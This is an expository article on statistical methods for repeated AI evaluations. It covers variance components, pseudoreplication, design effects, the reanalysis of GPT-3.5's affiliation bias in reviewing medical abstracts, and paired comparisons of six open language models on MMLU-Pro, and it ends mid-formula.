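# Statistical inference for repeated evaluations of AI systems across checkpoints and deployment instances

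## What is being sampled when an AI system is evaluated repeatedly

An evaluation of an AI system consists of items (questions or tasks), a procedure for presenting them to the system, and a rule for scoring the results. The system may be a language model, which writes text by drawing one word fragment after another from a probability distribution, or an agent, which is a language model that can use tools to act over many steps. Developers, customers and government institutes usually test a system more than once. They ask it the same questions several times, test it at successive points in its training and again after its provider has changed it, and test many copies side by side. Statistical inference for repeated evaluations is the set of methods they use to judge from the accumulated scores whether a system has changed, whether it is better than another, and whether the result would hold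 for other questions or other copies.

An evaluation can produce a thousand scores by asking a thousand questions or by asking one question a thousand times. The two datasets are the same size but provide very different amounts of evidence, and many of the statistical methods in this field exist to distinguish them.

### The levels of repetition

The easiest repeat is another run, in which the same system attempts the same item again. The answer can differ because the system draws its words at random. *Jais 3* (2026), which presents a family of Arabic-centred language models, reports three runs of each system on every benchmark. The prompts were identical, and only the random seed, the number that starts the random draws, changed. Almost 90% of the results moved by less than one point. The least stable benchmark had only 100 questions, and the standard deviation between its runs averaged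 3.1 points.

Evaluators can also repeat a test with new items. *WMIP* (2026), which tests how well language models keep track of a changing quantity, generates its questions by program. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy differed by up to 40 percentage points across four sets of questions generated by the same program. Evaluators can instead keep the items and reword the prompt. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that wording had little effect on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, where accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings. He also cites earlier work in which formatting alone produced a spread of 76 points, so a small effect on one benchmark does not imply a small effect on another.

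The remaining levels concern the system itself. A checkpoint is a system's weights (its learned numbers) saved at one step of training. Neighbouring checkpoints get somewhat different scores, and the Allen Institute for AI has measured this scatter as noise. A training seed fixes the random choices made during training, such as the order of the data, so the same recipe with a different seed produces a different trained system. A dated version is the release of a hosted service that its provider offers from a given day. A deployment instance is one running copy of a system, with its own context and tools.

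Papers use the word "seed" for different things. In *Jais 3* a new seed means a new run, and in *WMIP* it means new questions. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) it means retraining the system, and the resulting spread was roughly twice the ±3.4 points of uncertainty from sampling 1,000 items. "We used three seeds" therefore tells a reader almost nothing unless the paper specifies what changed with each seed. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) audited 628 papers and found that fewer than one in four even stated whether the evaluation had more than one run.

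### A statistical model for one score

Let $y_{sivr}$ be the score in run $r$ on item $i$, under prompt wording $v$, of the system that came from training seed $s$. A simple variance-component model splits it into parts:

$$y_{sivr} = \mu + a_s + b_i + c_v + (ab)_{si} + (bc)_{iv} + e_{sivr}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average. The term $a_s$ is the amount by which this trained system lies above or below other products of the same recipe, $b_i$ is the ease of the item, and $c_v$ is the effect of the wording. The bracketed terms are interactions: a trained system can be unusually good at one item, and a wording can help on some items and hurt on others. Whatever differs between runs when all of that stays the same goes into $e$. Each part averages zero and has its own variance, the variance component. If the parts are independent, and the evaluators cross $n_s$ seeds, $n_i$ items and $n_v$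 wordings with $n_r$ runs in every combination, the variance of the average score is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar y)=\frac{\sigma_a^2}{n_s}+\frac{\sigma_b^2}{n_i}+\frac{\sigma_c^2}{n_v}+\frac{\sigma_{ab}^2}{n_s n_i}+\frac{\sigma_{bc}^2}{n_i n_v}+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{n_s n_i n_v n_r}$$

and its square root is the standard error. Messing's version has further terms for the sampling temperature (a setting that makes answers more or less random) and for the language model that grades the answers, but it has the same form. For pass/fail items many analysts put the terms on the scale of log-odds instead of probabilities. The algebra is then less tidy and the logic is unchanged.

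The number of runs divides only the last term of the formula, so adding runs does not shrink the contribution of items. Nor does adding items shrink the contribution of training seeds. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter for agents, whose results depend on both the language model and the scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and turns its output into actions. Each of the nine benchmarks on one leaderboard had two or three scaffolds. With so few, even infinitely many further tasks would raise the reliability of the ranking of language models by at most about 0.10, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the same data, rankings of complete systems, language model plus scaffold, were very reliable (0.935 to 0.994), but the reliability of rankings of language models alone ranged from 0.148 to 0.841, depending on the benchmark.

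Whether a term belongs in the standard error depends on whether the analyst treats it as fixed or random. A fixed effect is a constant for a level that was actually studied, while a random effect is a draw from a larger population of levels, usually assumed to be normally distributed (Hagmann, Meier and Riezler, 2023, *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research*). Gelman (2005), in *Analysis of variance*, bases the distinction on the purpose of the analysis, with fixed effects used for inference about the existing levels of a factor and random effects for inference about new ones. Statisticians also use other definitions, and Gelman cautioned in a blog post, *Why I don’t use the term “fixed and random effects”* (2005), that a factor that is fixed under one definition need not be fixed under another. For evaluations, the relevant definition is the one based on existing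 and new levels.

Gelman and Hill's *Data Analysis Using Regression and Multilevel/Hierarchical Models* treats fixed effects as random effects whose variance the analyst has set to zero or infinity. All groups share one value when the variance is zero, and each group's estimate depends only on its own data when the variance is infinite. A variance between these extremes gives partial pooling, which moves each group's estimate part of the way towards the average of all groups, and further when the group has little data.

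The same factor can be fixed in one study and random in another. Messing treats language models as fixed, because analysts choose them on purpose and usually have no population of them in mind. Hardy and colleagues treat them as draws from the population of leading models. Both choices are defensible, but the second assumes exchangeability, meaning that swapping the units' labels would not change what the analyst expects of them. Test items, for example, are exchangeable if nobody has reason, before seeing scores, to expect item 12 to be harder than item 80. If half the items are algebra and half geometry, the analyst can add a term for topic, and the items then need to be exchangeable only within each topic. Messing considers prompt wordings exchangeable only if they keep the task, inserted content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring the same. Successive dated versions of a model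 fit the assumption much less well, because they come in an order and the provider changed the later one on purpose.

Bolker (2015), in *Linear and generalized linear mixed models*, advises analysts to consider treating a factor as fixed when it has fewer than five levels, even if they want to generalize to the whole population. Three or four levels provide very little information about the variance among levels.

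### One hundred items, ten runs each

Suppose one trained system attempts 100 items ten times each, under one wording, and succeeds in 600 of the 1,000 runs, for an accuracy of 0.60. Suppose the items' success probabilities have a variance of 0.16, and the variance between runs on the same item averages 0.08. The two add up to 0.24, or 0.60 × 0.40, which is the total variance of pass/fail scores at that accuracy. For example, a benchmark would have these values if the system always solved 44 items, never solved 24, and solved the other 32 half the time.

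If the claim concerns only these 100 items, only the runs are random, and the standard error is √(0.08/1,000), or about 0.009. If the claim concerns new items like these, the choice of items also adds uncertainty, and the standard error is √(0.16/100 + 0.08/1,000), or about 0.041. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls the first target benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. According to NIST's summary of the report, some pairs of language models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

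An analyst who treats all 1,000 runs as independent gets a standard error of √(0.24/1,000), or about 0.015. This is too large for the claim about these items and far too small for the claim about new ones. It would be correct if each run had used a different item.

The intraclass correlation measures how much the runs on one item resemble each other. It is the share of the total variance that lies between items, here ρ = 0.16/0.24, or two thirds. With m runs per item, the variance of the average is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for the same number of independent scores. This factor, called the design effect, is 1 + 9 × ⅔ = 7 here. Dividing the 1,000 runs by 7 gives an effective sample size of about 143. The 900 runs after the first pass therefore added about as much precision as running 43 extra items once each, and infinitely many repeat runs would have added only as much as 50 extra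 items.

How much repeated runs reduce the overall variance depends on how it divides into variance between runs and variance between items. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works through a case in which item difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial. The variance between runs is then twice the variance between items, so four runs per item halve the overall variance, and repetition can remove at most two thirds of it. In the 100-item example, the limit is one third. Repetition helps little in Messing's MMLU data, where a plan that repeated every call three times had 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a plan that used the same budget for more items and, once those ran out, more wordings.

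Items can also come in groups, and the same arithmetic applies one level up. MGSM contains 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages, for 2,500 questions in all. For one of Anthropic's language models, Miller computed a standard error of 0.86 points when he ignored the grouping and 1.62 points when he allowed for it. Squaring the ratio of these errors gives a design effect of about 3.5. This implies an intraclass correlation near 0.28, and means the 2,500 questions give about as much information as 700 independent ones.

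The 95% interval from 0.52 to 0.68 is rough. It extends 1.96 standard errors either way, which relies on a normal approximation, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using that approximation with fewer than a few hundred data points. For a claim about new items, the example has 100.

### Pseudoreplication

The 0.015 figure is an example of an old error, which Hurlbert (1984) named pseudoreplication in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*. He defined it as testing for a treatment effect with data in which the treatments are not replicated or the replicates are not statistically independent. He examined 176 experimental studies and found the error in 27% of them, and in 48% of those that used inferential statistics. Statistics Done Wrong's *Pseudoreplication* gives a medical example with almost the same numbers as the 100-item example. Researchers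 measure the blood pressure of 100 patients on ten days and count 1,000 data points. A patient with a genetic tendency to low blood pressure is then counted ten times, and the significance test is far too favourable.

The analyst can correct for this by averaging the ten values for each patient (or item) and working with the 100 averages, or by fitting a model with a random effect for the patient. For psychological studies of language models, *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) also recommends defining the unit of analysis in advance and reporting the number of clusters and the intraclass correlation.

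According to the less often quoted second half of Hurlbert's definition, the fault lies in using an error term that does not suit the hypothesis, not in repetition itself. In the 100-item example, the ten runs per item are valid replicates for a claim about those 100 items. They become pseudoreplicates only when someone uses them to support a claim about new items. Readers therefore cannot judge whether there was pseudoreplication until someone states the claim.

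### Adding the training seed

Suppose now that retraining the same recipe with new seeds moves accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.02, a variance of 0.0004. With the interaction between seed and item left out, the standard errors become:

| Claim | What is random | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| This trained system, these 100 items | runs | 0.009 |
| This trained system, new items like these | runs, items | 0.041 |
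| The training recipe, these 100 items | runs, seeds | 0.022 |
| The training recipe, new items like these | runs, items, seeds | 0.046 |

The 0.02 has to come from a source other than the 1,000 runs, because all of those scores contain the same value $a_1$, the luck of this one training run. Their average estimates $\mu + a_1$, and $a_1$ cancels from the differences between them. A million runs on the same 100 items would determine $\mu + a_1$ for those items to within a thousandth, but would not show how much of it is $\mu$ and how much is $a_1$.

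Only retraining can show how much scores vary between training runs, and a few runs give an imprecise estimate. If the scores of three retrained systems have a standard deviation of 0.02, the usual 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 0.01 to about 0.13, assuming a normal distribution. Researchers nevertheless often have only three runs. *From transcription to semantic corpus analysis* (2026) reports standard deviations from 0.013 to 0.029, depending on the measure, for a Latin language model retrained with three seeds. The largest was for the share of searches that returned the right passage first. Resampling the test sentences gave a 95% interval of about ±0.03 for that measure, which implies a sampling standard error of about 0.015. Variation between training runs therefore probably affected that measure more than the choice of test sentences did.

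Chance variation in training matters when a researcher reports that one training method beats another, but not when a customer wants to know how good a particular hosted system is, because the customer will use that same trained system. Hagmann and colleagues state that an experiment on a single training configuration and a single test set supports statements only about that configuration and that test set.

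### Independent runs and independent subjects

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that language models can give independent answers to the same question because each run can start afresh, while people cannot completely forget what they thought the first time. The runs are conditionally independent, meaning that they are separate draws from one distribution only when the system and the prompt are held fixed.

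One hundred people who each answer a question once are independent in a stronger sense than one hundred runs of one AI system. The people differ in upbringing and knowledge, so their answers show how people vary. The runs all use the same weights, so they are like a hundred rolls of a single die. The rolls are independent, but they provide information only about that die, not about how much dice from the same factory differ. This distinction determines whether repeated reviews of medical abstracts by GPT-3.5 can be treated as a sample of reviewers.

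Even conditional independence needs checking. Anand had language models grade the same answers three times to measure how consistent each grader was. The service that relayed the requests was storing earlier responses, and at first 99.8% of the repeated requests returned byte-for-byte copies of them. The measured variance between runs was therefore zero, which could have been mistaken for perfect consistency in the graders.

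Infrastructure shared by many runs can also affect all their results together. Anthropic ran a Claude model on the same tasks with the same scaffold under six settings for computing resources. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of runs under the strictest setting to 0.5% with no limit. A hundred runs under one setting are all subject to its error rate, so the variation among them doesn't show what results another setting would have produced.

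Setting the temperature to zero makes the system always pick its likeliest next word fragment, which can reduce run-to-run noise. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test of systems that interpret images and video, used this setting and found standard deviations below 0.5 points over three seeds. The evaluators warned against treating this figure as a confidence interval, because the choice of items is the larger source of uncertainty and rerunning with different seeds does not measure it. Miller shows that a temperature of zero can even increase the uncertainty from the choice of items. If success probabilities on true/false items are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the setting rounds each of them to 0 or 1, which triples the variance between items from 1/12 to 1/4.

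To interpret any repeated evaluation, we therefore need to know what the evaluators drew at random, from what population, and which claim that draw supports. Runs are usually known to be random draws because a random number generator produced them, whereas the random sampling of items is usually an assumption. Miller describes the population behind a benchmark as hypothetical, infinite and unseen, and a claim about new items is reliable only to the extent that they resemble the benchmark's items. It is hard to name a population from which a single dated version of a service was drawn, so its results support claims only about that version.

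## Prompting one model many times: GPT-3.5 reviewing medical abstracts

Peer reviewers who can see where an author works may favour well-known universities. *Affiliation Bias in Peer Review of Abstracts by a Large Language Model* (von Wedel, Schmitt and colleagues, 2024), published in JAMA, tested whether GPT-3.5 does the same. The researchers had it accept or reject 30 medical abstracts, each shown under 30 different university names. They ran each of the 900 combinations 250 times, for 225,000 decisions. They got the names by asking ChatGPT for ten "top-tier", ten "mid-tier" and ten "low-tier" medical research universities.

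GPT-3.5 accepted 38.4% of the abstracts under top-tier names, 37.5% under mid-tier names and 36.7% under low-tier names. Adjacent tiers differed by less than one percentage point, but with 75,000 decisions per tier the differences were highly significant in a standard test of proportions, and the researchers reported a bias. Three critics objected in a letter to JAMA, and von Wedel and two co-authors replied. The critics and a fourth colleague then fully reanalysed the data in *Establishing best practices in large language model research* (Gallo, Baiocchi and colleagues, 2024).

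### Two analyses of 225,000 decisions

Gallo and colleagues fitted a simple logistic regression and a mixed-effects logistic regression. The simple regression treats all the decisions as independent, much as the original test did. The mixed-effects regression adds random effects for abstract and university, which allows for similarity among decisions that share either one. Both models produce odds ratios, which here are the odds of acceptance in one tier divided by the odds in the mid-tier.

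| Compared with mid-tier | Odds ratio, decisions independent (95% interval) | Odds ratio, random effects (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Top-tier | 1.04 (1.02–1.06), p < 0.001 | 1.07 (0.95–1.22), p = 0.27 |
| Low-tier | 0.97 (0.95–0.99), p = 0.002 | 0.94 (0.83–1.07), p = 0.36 |

With random effects, both intervals include 1. Gallo and colleagues found no evidence of bias and described their reanalysis as "essentially nullifying the study's conclusions". They estimated the intraclass correlation at 0.69.

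The two regressions measure different things, which is why the top-tier odds ratio moved away from 1 even though the evidence for it got weaker. Simple logistic regression compares the odds of acceptance after averaging over all the abstracts, while the mixed model compares the odds for a single abstract. Some abstracts are so good or so bad that GPT-3.5 nearly always makes the same decision, whatever the university, and these pull the averaged odds ratio towards 1.

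A standard approximation converts one scale to the other by multiplying the log odds ratio by √(1 + 0.346σ²), where σ² is the total variance of the random effects. Logistic models usually take the variance between runs to be π²/3, or about 3.3, so an intraclass correlation of 0.69 implies a σ² of about 7.3 and a multiplier of 1.88. This raises the log odds ratio from 0.038 to 0.072, which is an odds ratio of 1.07. The estimate therefore hardly changed except in scale, and the important change is in the width of the interval.

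### Where the figure of 1.45 comes from

Gallo and colleagues also calculated an effective sample size. With the design effect from the 100-item example, 250 runs of one combination are worth

$$\frac{250}{1+249\times 0.69}=\frac{250}{172.8}\approx 1.45$$

independent decisions. The first ten runs already give 1.39, and infinitely many would give 1/0.69, which is also 1.45 after rounding. By this measure the whole study contained about 1,300 independent decisions.

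The 0.69 is probably a correlation on the log-odds scale, but the formula requires the correlation between accept/reject decisions. The same spread between combinations gives a correlation of about 0.5 between decisions, and an effective sample size of about 2. The difference matters little in practice, because the effective sample size is tiny either way.

A bigger problem is that the 1.45 applies to the average acceptance rate, while the researchers wanted to know about the difference between tiers. It is the number of different combinations, each reviewed once, that would be as informative about the average as 250 reviews of a single combination. The formula is misleading for the difference between tiers.

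Gallo and colleagues used the same reasoning to calculate power, the chance that a study will detect a difference of a given size. They borrowed the method from cluster randomized trials, which assign whole groups, such as hospitals, to one treatment or the other. For a true difference of five percentage points and 300 combinations per tier, power fell from 100% to 33%. But an unusually good hospital distorts the comparison in a cluster randomized trial because it contributes to only one treatment group. In the GPT-3.5 study, every abstract appeared under all 30 universities, so an unusually good abstract raised the acceptance rate of all three tiers by about the same amount, and most of its effect cancelled.

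The published intervals show that most of the design effect of 173 cancelled in the tier comparison. The full effect would make the standard error 13 times as large as in simple logistic regression, and the interval around 1.04 would run from 0.79 to 1.37. The mixed model's interval, converted back to the same scale, runs only from about 0.97 to 1.11. This corresponds to a variance about ten times that of the simple analysis, which is still a serious correction. With that variance, a five-point difference would have been about six standard errors, so this design would almost certainly have detected it.

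### What the tier comparison depends on

On the scale of percentages, the variance of the gap between two tiers is approximately

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar y_{\text{top}}-\bar y_{\text{mid}})=2\left(\frac{\sigma_u^2}{10}+\frac{\sigma_{bt}^2}{30}+\frac{\sigma_{bu}^2}{300}+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{75{,}000}\right)$$

Here $\sigma_u^2$ is the variance between universities in the same tier, $\sigma_{bt}^2$ is the variance in the effect of a tier across abstracts, $\sigma_{bu}^2$ is the variance specific to each combination of abstract and university, and $\sigma_e^2$ is the variance between runs. The overall quality of the abstracts does not appear because it cancels.

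The 250 repeats affect only the last term, which is already negligible. The first term is probably the largest, since each tier has only ten universities. The mixed model's interval implies a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points for the gap. If nearly all of this comes from the universities, the standard deviation among universities within a tier is about 1.7 points. That is almost twice the 0.9-point gap between the top and middle tiers, so ten other top-tier names could easily have produced a different gap.

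Gallo and colleagues wrote that the original researchers could have included more abstracts to get adequate power. More abstracts would shrink the second and third terms but not the first. The original researchers mainly needed more universities to learn about tiers.

The reanalysis may still understate the uncertainty, because its statistical model omitted $\sigma_{bt}^2$ and $\sigma_{bu}^2$. We can infer this from the Akaike information criterion (a score for comparing models), which equals minus twice the log-likelihood plus two for every estimated parameter. The log-likelihood was −90,531 and the criterion was 181,072, so the model had five parameters. An intercept, two tier effects and two variances, one for abstracts and one for universities, account for all five. If a prestigious name helps mediocre abstracts but makes no difference to excellent ones, for example, the interval is too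 narrow for a claim about new abstracts. The repeats are precise enough to show whether tier effects vary much between abstracts, since with 250 runs the acceptance rate of each combination has a standard error of at most 3.2 points.

The table uses the mid-tier as the reference in both rows, so it omits the comparison with the widest gap, 1.7 points between the top and low tiers. In a balanced design all three comparisons have about the same standard error, so we can estimate the missing result from the published p-values. From these p-values, the top tier is 1.10 standard errors above the middle and the low tier is 0.92 below it, so the top and low tiers are about 2.0 standard errors apart, which gives a p-value near 0.05. We can't tell which side of 0.05 it falls on because of rounding and the small number of universities. This is weak evidence of bias, but "no evidence" is too strong,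 and an interval that reaches 1.22 doesn't show that GPT-3.5 is unbiased.

### The original researchers' reply

According to Gallo and colleagues, von Wedel and two co-authors suggested in their reply that repeated responses might count as independent samples because the model is complex and its output is partly random. They also called for further evaluation before anyone claimed a consensus. Gallo and colleagues compare the experiment to asking one person, who forgets each answer, the same survey question 250 times and then analysing the answers as if they came from 250 people.

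Each side is right about a different claim. If every run starts afresh, the runs are independent given the prompt, and the number of runs is the right sample size for estimating how often GPT-3.5 accepts that prompt. The model's complexity is irrelevant to this argument, since a simple random number generator would also give independent draws. However, randomness in the output does not increase the sample of universities beyond ten.

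| Claim about the 0.9-point gap between the top and middle tiers | What is random | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| These abstracts, these universities | runs | under 0.25 points |
| These abstracts, other universities like these | runs, universities | about 0.8 points |
| Other abstracts as well | runs, universities, abstracts | 0.8 points or more |

The original result holds for the claim in the top row. The simple analysis gives a standard error of 0.25 points, which is a little too large because it treats differences between abstracts as noise between runs. GPT-3.5 did accept these 30 abstracts slightly more often under these ten top-tier names than under these ten mid-tier names. But few people care about those particular names, since a journal that used GPT-3.5 as a reviewer would receive other abstracts from other places.

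The wider claims require treating the universities as a sample, which is awkward because ChatGPT picked them. It presumably named the most typical members of each tier, and these may vary less than the tier as a whole. There is a reasonable case for treating the ten top-tier universities as fixed, since few others might qualify, but the case is much weaker for the low tier, where ten names can only be a small selection.

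None of these analyses has a term for the reviewer, since there was only one. By contrast, *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* describes an experiment in which 4,147 scientists from six disciplines rated abstracts whose listed countries and universities varied. Unlike the 225,000 decisions by GPT-3.5, those data can show how much reviewers differ from one another. A claim about language models in general would require testing other models.

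Studies of other models do find the bias. *Prestige over merit* (2025) found that a language model recommended rejecting identical manuscripts about 25% less often when the authors' identities were revealed, mainly because of institutional prestige. In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2026) varied the affiliation, gender, seniority and publication history attached to papers and consistently found a strong affiliation bias in language models' reviews. These results don't show how large the effect was in GPT-3.5, but they are another reason not to treat the reanalysis as proof that there was none.

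### Model responses as participants

Psychologists face the same issue when they give language models questionnaires designed for people. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, gives the example of a researcher who collects 1,000 completions from one model and analyses them as 1,000 participants. Lin accepts that completions in fresh contexts may be conditionally independent, but not in the way that different people's answers are. If the questions all come in one conversation, even conditional independence fails, because each answer becomes part of the context for the next. (Runs of agent tasks can also depend on each other, and overdispersion, meaning more variation in counts than independent trials with one success probability would give, is a sign of this.)

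Using one model in place of many people can change an experiment's results as well as its error bars. Lin cites work by Aher and colleagues in which language-model agents reproduced human behaviour in ultimatum games, where one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. The agents did not reproduce the wisdom of crowds. A crowd's average guess is often good because people make different mistakes, which partly cancel. Agents that run on one model tend to make the same mistake, so averaging their guesses does not remove it.

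Answers from a model also tend to vary less than answers from people. In another of Lin's examples, a manipulation shifts moral ratings significantly even though all the ratings lie within 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. The shift might be real but too small to matter. Low variance also distorts planning. In work that Lin cites in the workflow paper, researchers who put statistics from model responses into a standard power formula greatly underestimated the sample size they would need.

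Lin's remedy starts from the experimental unit, which the workflow paper defines as the smallest entity that the researcher independently samples or manipulates. A single response is only the unit of observation. In a comparison of several models, the experimental unit is the model. In the GPT-3.5 study, it would be the university, because each university belongs to a single tier. An analyst could average the 7,500 decisions for each university and compare the ten averages from one tier with the ten from another. This would deal with most of the problem that the mixed model addresses and make the small sample size obvious.

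Conventional cluster-robust standard errors, which correct for clustering by estimating uncertainty from the variation between clusters, are also unreliable when there are few clusters. In that case, Lin recommends bias-corrected versions or sensitivity analyses. Lin also recommends basing the planned sample size on the number of independent units rather than the number of responses.

### Stable answers to unstable questions

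Repeated runs can agree almost perfectly and still give a poor measurement. In *Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models*, Tian (2026) asked seven models to rate "a human" and "an AI system" from 1 to 7 on eight attributes, such as creativity and trustworthiness. The ratings came from separate prompts in English and Chinese, with four wordings (templates) in each language. Six models answered every prompt eight times and the seventh answered each five times, for a total of 6,784 responses.

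Across the models, the intraclass correlation of a single answer had a median of 0.93 and ranged from 0.53 to 0.96. For the median model, all valid answers were identical on 71% of prompts. Tian then examined the quantity of interest, the difference between the AI and human ratings. Differences calculated from odd-numbered and even-numbered repeats correlated at 0.98, but those from different templates correlated at only 0.53 on average, and those from English and Chinese prompts at 0.56.

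The relevant comparison is between 0.98 and 0.53, since the 0.93 concerns raw ratings. Three months later, Tian ran the same checkpoints on different servers with a longer output limit, and the differences in that run correlated with the original ones at 0.93. Changing the wording therefore mattered much more than changing the date, server and output limit together.

The correlation between templates also suggests how many templates such a study needs. If templates are exchangeable, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the correlation between the averages of two sets of $k$ templates as $kr/(1+(k-1)r)$. With $r = 0.53$, results averaged over four templates would correlate at about 0.82 with results from four new ones. Reaching 0.90 would take eight templates, and extra repeats would barely help. But these templates were not all alike. The fourth called the human "it" in English, and in both languages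 it produced the most unusable answers and agreed least with the others. For moral judgment, even the direction of the difference depended on the template.

A variance-component analysis could easily hide this. In Tian's mixed model, the combination of language and template accounted for only 3.5% of the variance, and 81.4% was residual. Little of this residual can be noise between runs, because each data point was already an average over repeats, and the repeats agreed closely. Most of it must therefore come from interactions, in which a wording raises one model's rating on one attribute and lowers another's. The 3.5% covers only the shifts that a wording causes across all models and attributes.

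Rewording a prompt doesn't always add much information. Gallo and colleagues also analysed an earlier experiment on medical diagnosis that used five prompting strategies, and found an intraclass correlation of 0.73, about as high as for the identical prompts in the GPT-3.5 study. Whether a model gets a diagnosis right probably depends mainly on the case, whereas its answers about humans and machines can depend heavily on how the researcher asks. A small pilot with several wordings and a few runs of each would show whether rewording adds much information for a given task.

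Repeating a prompt also repeats any fault in the procedure. Tian limited rating answers to 12 tokens, the word fragments that language models produce. One model, gpt-oss-20b, writes out its reasoning before it answers, and all 1,024 of its responses came back empty. These results were consistent but contained no information about how the model would have rated anything.

For claims about more than a single system, Tian used the model as the unit of analysis, which left seven data points per attribute. With so few, a 95% interval extends 2.45 standard errors either side of the estimate instead of 1.96. Tian also used a sign-flip test, which compares the observed result with the results from all 128 ways of assigning plus and minus signs to the seven data points. The two-sided p-value therefore can't fall below 2/128, or about 0.016, however many times each model answers.

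Even seven may overstate the number of independent models, because two belonged to Meta's Llama family. With seven separate models, five of the eight attributes showed a significant difference after correction for multiple testing. When Tian averaged the two Llama models and counted six families, only creativity and intrinsic worth remained significant, both in favour of the human.

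## Comparing systems on the same tasks: a six-model test and the UK AI Security Institute's hierarchical models

People choosing between AI systems usually want to know which of several particular products is better. For that question, the systems are fixed and only the items and runs are random. If all the systems attempt the same items, the analyst can also compare them item by item, so that an item that is hard for every system doesn't count against any one of them.

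*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compares six openly available language models in this way. It analyzes their answers to 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder, 14-subject successor to the MMLU exam, which the benchmark's publishers had already released. Mandujano Reyes chose models with similar scores so that their ranking would be in doubt. Accuracy ranged from 23.8% for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 to 29.1% for Mistral-7B-v0.1, with a standard error of slightly more than one percentage point for each model.

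### Paired and clustered standard errors

The statistical model for the score of system $m$ on question $i$ is

$$y_{im}=\mu+\alpha_m+b_i+e_{im}$$

Here $\alpha_m$ is the fixed effect of the system and $b_i$ is the random effect of the question. The residual $e_{im}$ contains the system's particular strength or weakness on that question, plus the randomness of a single run. Questions are crossed with systems, meaning that every system answers every question, so all six scores on a question share the same $b_i$. Subtracting one system's score from another's removes it:

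$$d_i=y_{iA}-y_{iB}=(\alpha_A-\alpha_B)+(e_{iA}-e_{iB})$$

Miller computes his paired standard error from these differences as $\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(d_i)/n}$, where $n$ is the number of questions. With two systems, the mixed model gives exactly the same standard error, because its residual variance is half of $\mathrm{Var}(d_i)$ and the variance of the gap between the systems is twice the residual variance divided by $n$.

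Pairing reduces the standard error more when the systems tend to do badly on the same questions. If their scores have correlation $r$, the paired standard error is $\sqrt{SE_A^2+SE_B^2-2r\,SE_A\,SE_B}$. For the best and worst of the six systems, the unpaired standard error is 1.61 points and the paired one is 1.28, which implies a correlation of about 0.37. An unpaired test would need nearly 60% more questions to be as precise.

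Questions that come in clusters, such as several questions about one passage of text, need a further correction. Miller's formula for a paired comparison with clusters $c$ is

$$SE=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c\Big(\sum_{i\in c}(d_i-\bar d)\Big)^2}$$

The clustered formula adds up the deviations within each cluster before squaring them. If the deviations in a cluster tend to have the same sign, the standard error grows. If they are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the result is about the same as with the simple formula. For Anthropic's language models, the version for single scores raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points on DROP, a reading-comprehension test, but only from 0.46 to 0.51 on RACE-H, another reading test.

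Mandujano Reyes handles clusters with a random effect $u_c$ for each subject, and presents Miller's clustered formulas as special cases. This claim holds for a single system's average score, provided that questions are equally correlated in every cluster. For a comparison, it holds only if the gap between the two systems is the same in every subject, because $u_c$ cancels from the differences just as $b_i$ does. To match Miller's formula when gaps vary, the statistical model needs another random effect for each combination of system and subject. The published results show that $u_c$ alone does not affect comparisons, since adding it to a model that already included question effects left the overall test for differences among the six systems at F = 4.45.

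### Which ranking claims survived

Six systems make 15 pairs, and testing every pair at the 5% level gives 15 chances of a false alarm. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good systems, which make six pairs, and found at least one significant difference in 19% of the simulations. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, reduced this to 4%.

In the real data, five gaps were significant before correction:

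| Higher and lower system | Gap (points) | p, paired test | p, mixed model | Survives Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 5.3 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | in both |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 4.0 | 0.001 | 0.002 | in both |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1, Yi-6B | 3.8 | 0.003 | 0.0034 | paired test only |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1, Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 3.7 | 0.009 | 0.005 | in neither |
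| Yi-6B-Chat, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 3.3 | 0.010 | 0.010 | in neither |

The correction removed the last two claims, leaving three significant gaps. Without pairing, we calculate from the published standard errors that only the largest gap would survive a Bonferroni correction, although unpaired tests also found five significant gaps before correction.

The third claim narrowly misses the mixed model's Bonferroni cutoff of 0.0033. Mandujano Reyes uses it to illustrate how a borderline claim can depend on which of two defensible procedures the analyst picks. The claim is better supported than this suggests, because Bonferroni is stricter than necessary. Holm's correction gives the same guarantee but compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/15, the next with 0.05/14 and the third with 0.05/13, or 0.0038. The claim passes this test, and it also passes Tukey's correction for comparing all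 pairs (p = 0.040), though that correction is only approximate here.

None of the three surviving claims separates neighbours in the ranking. The test was too small for that. Miller's sample-size formula, with one run per question, is

$$n=\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(d_i)}{\delta^2}$$

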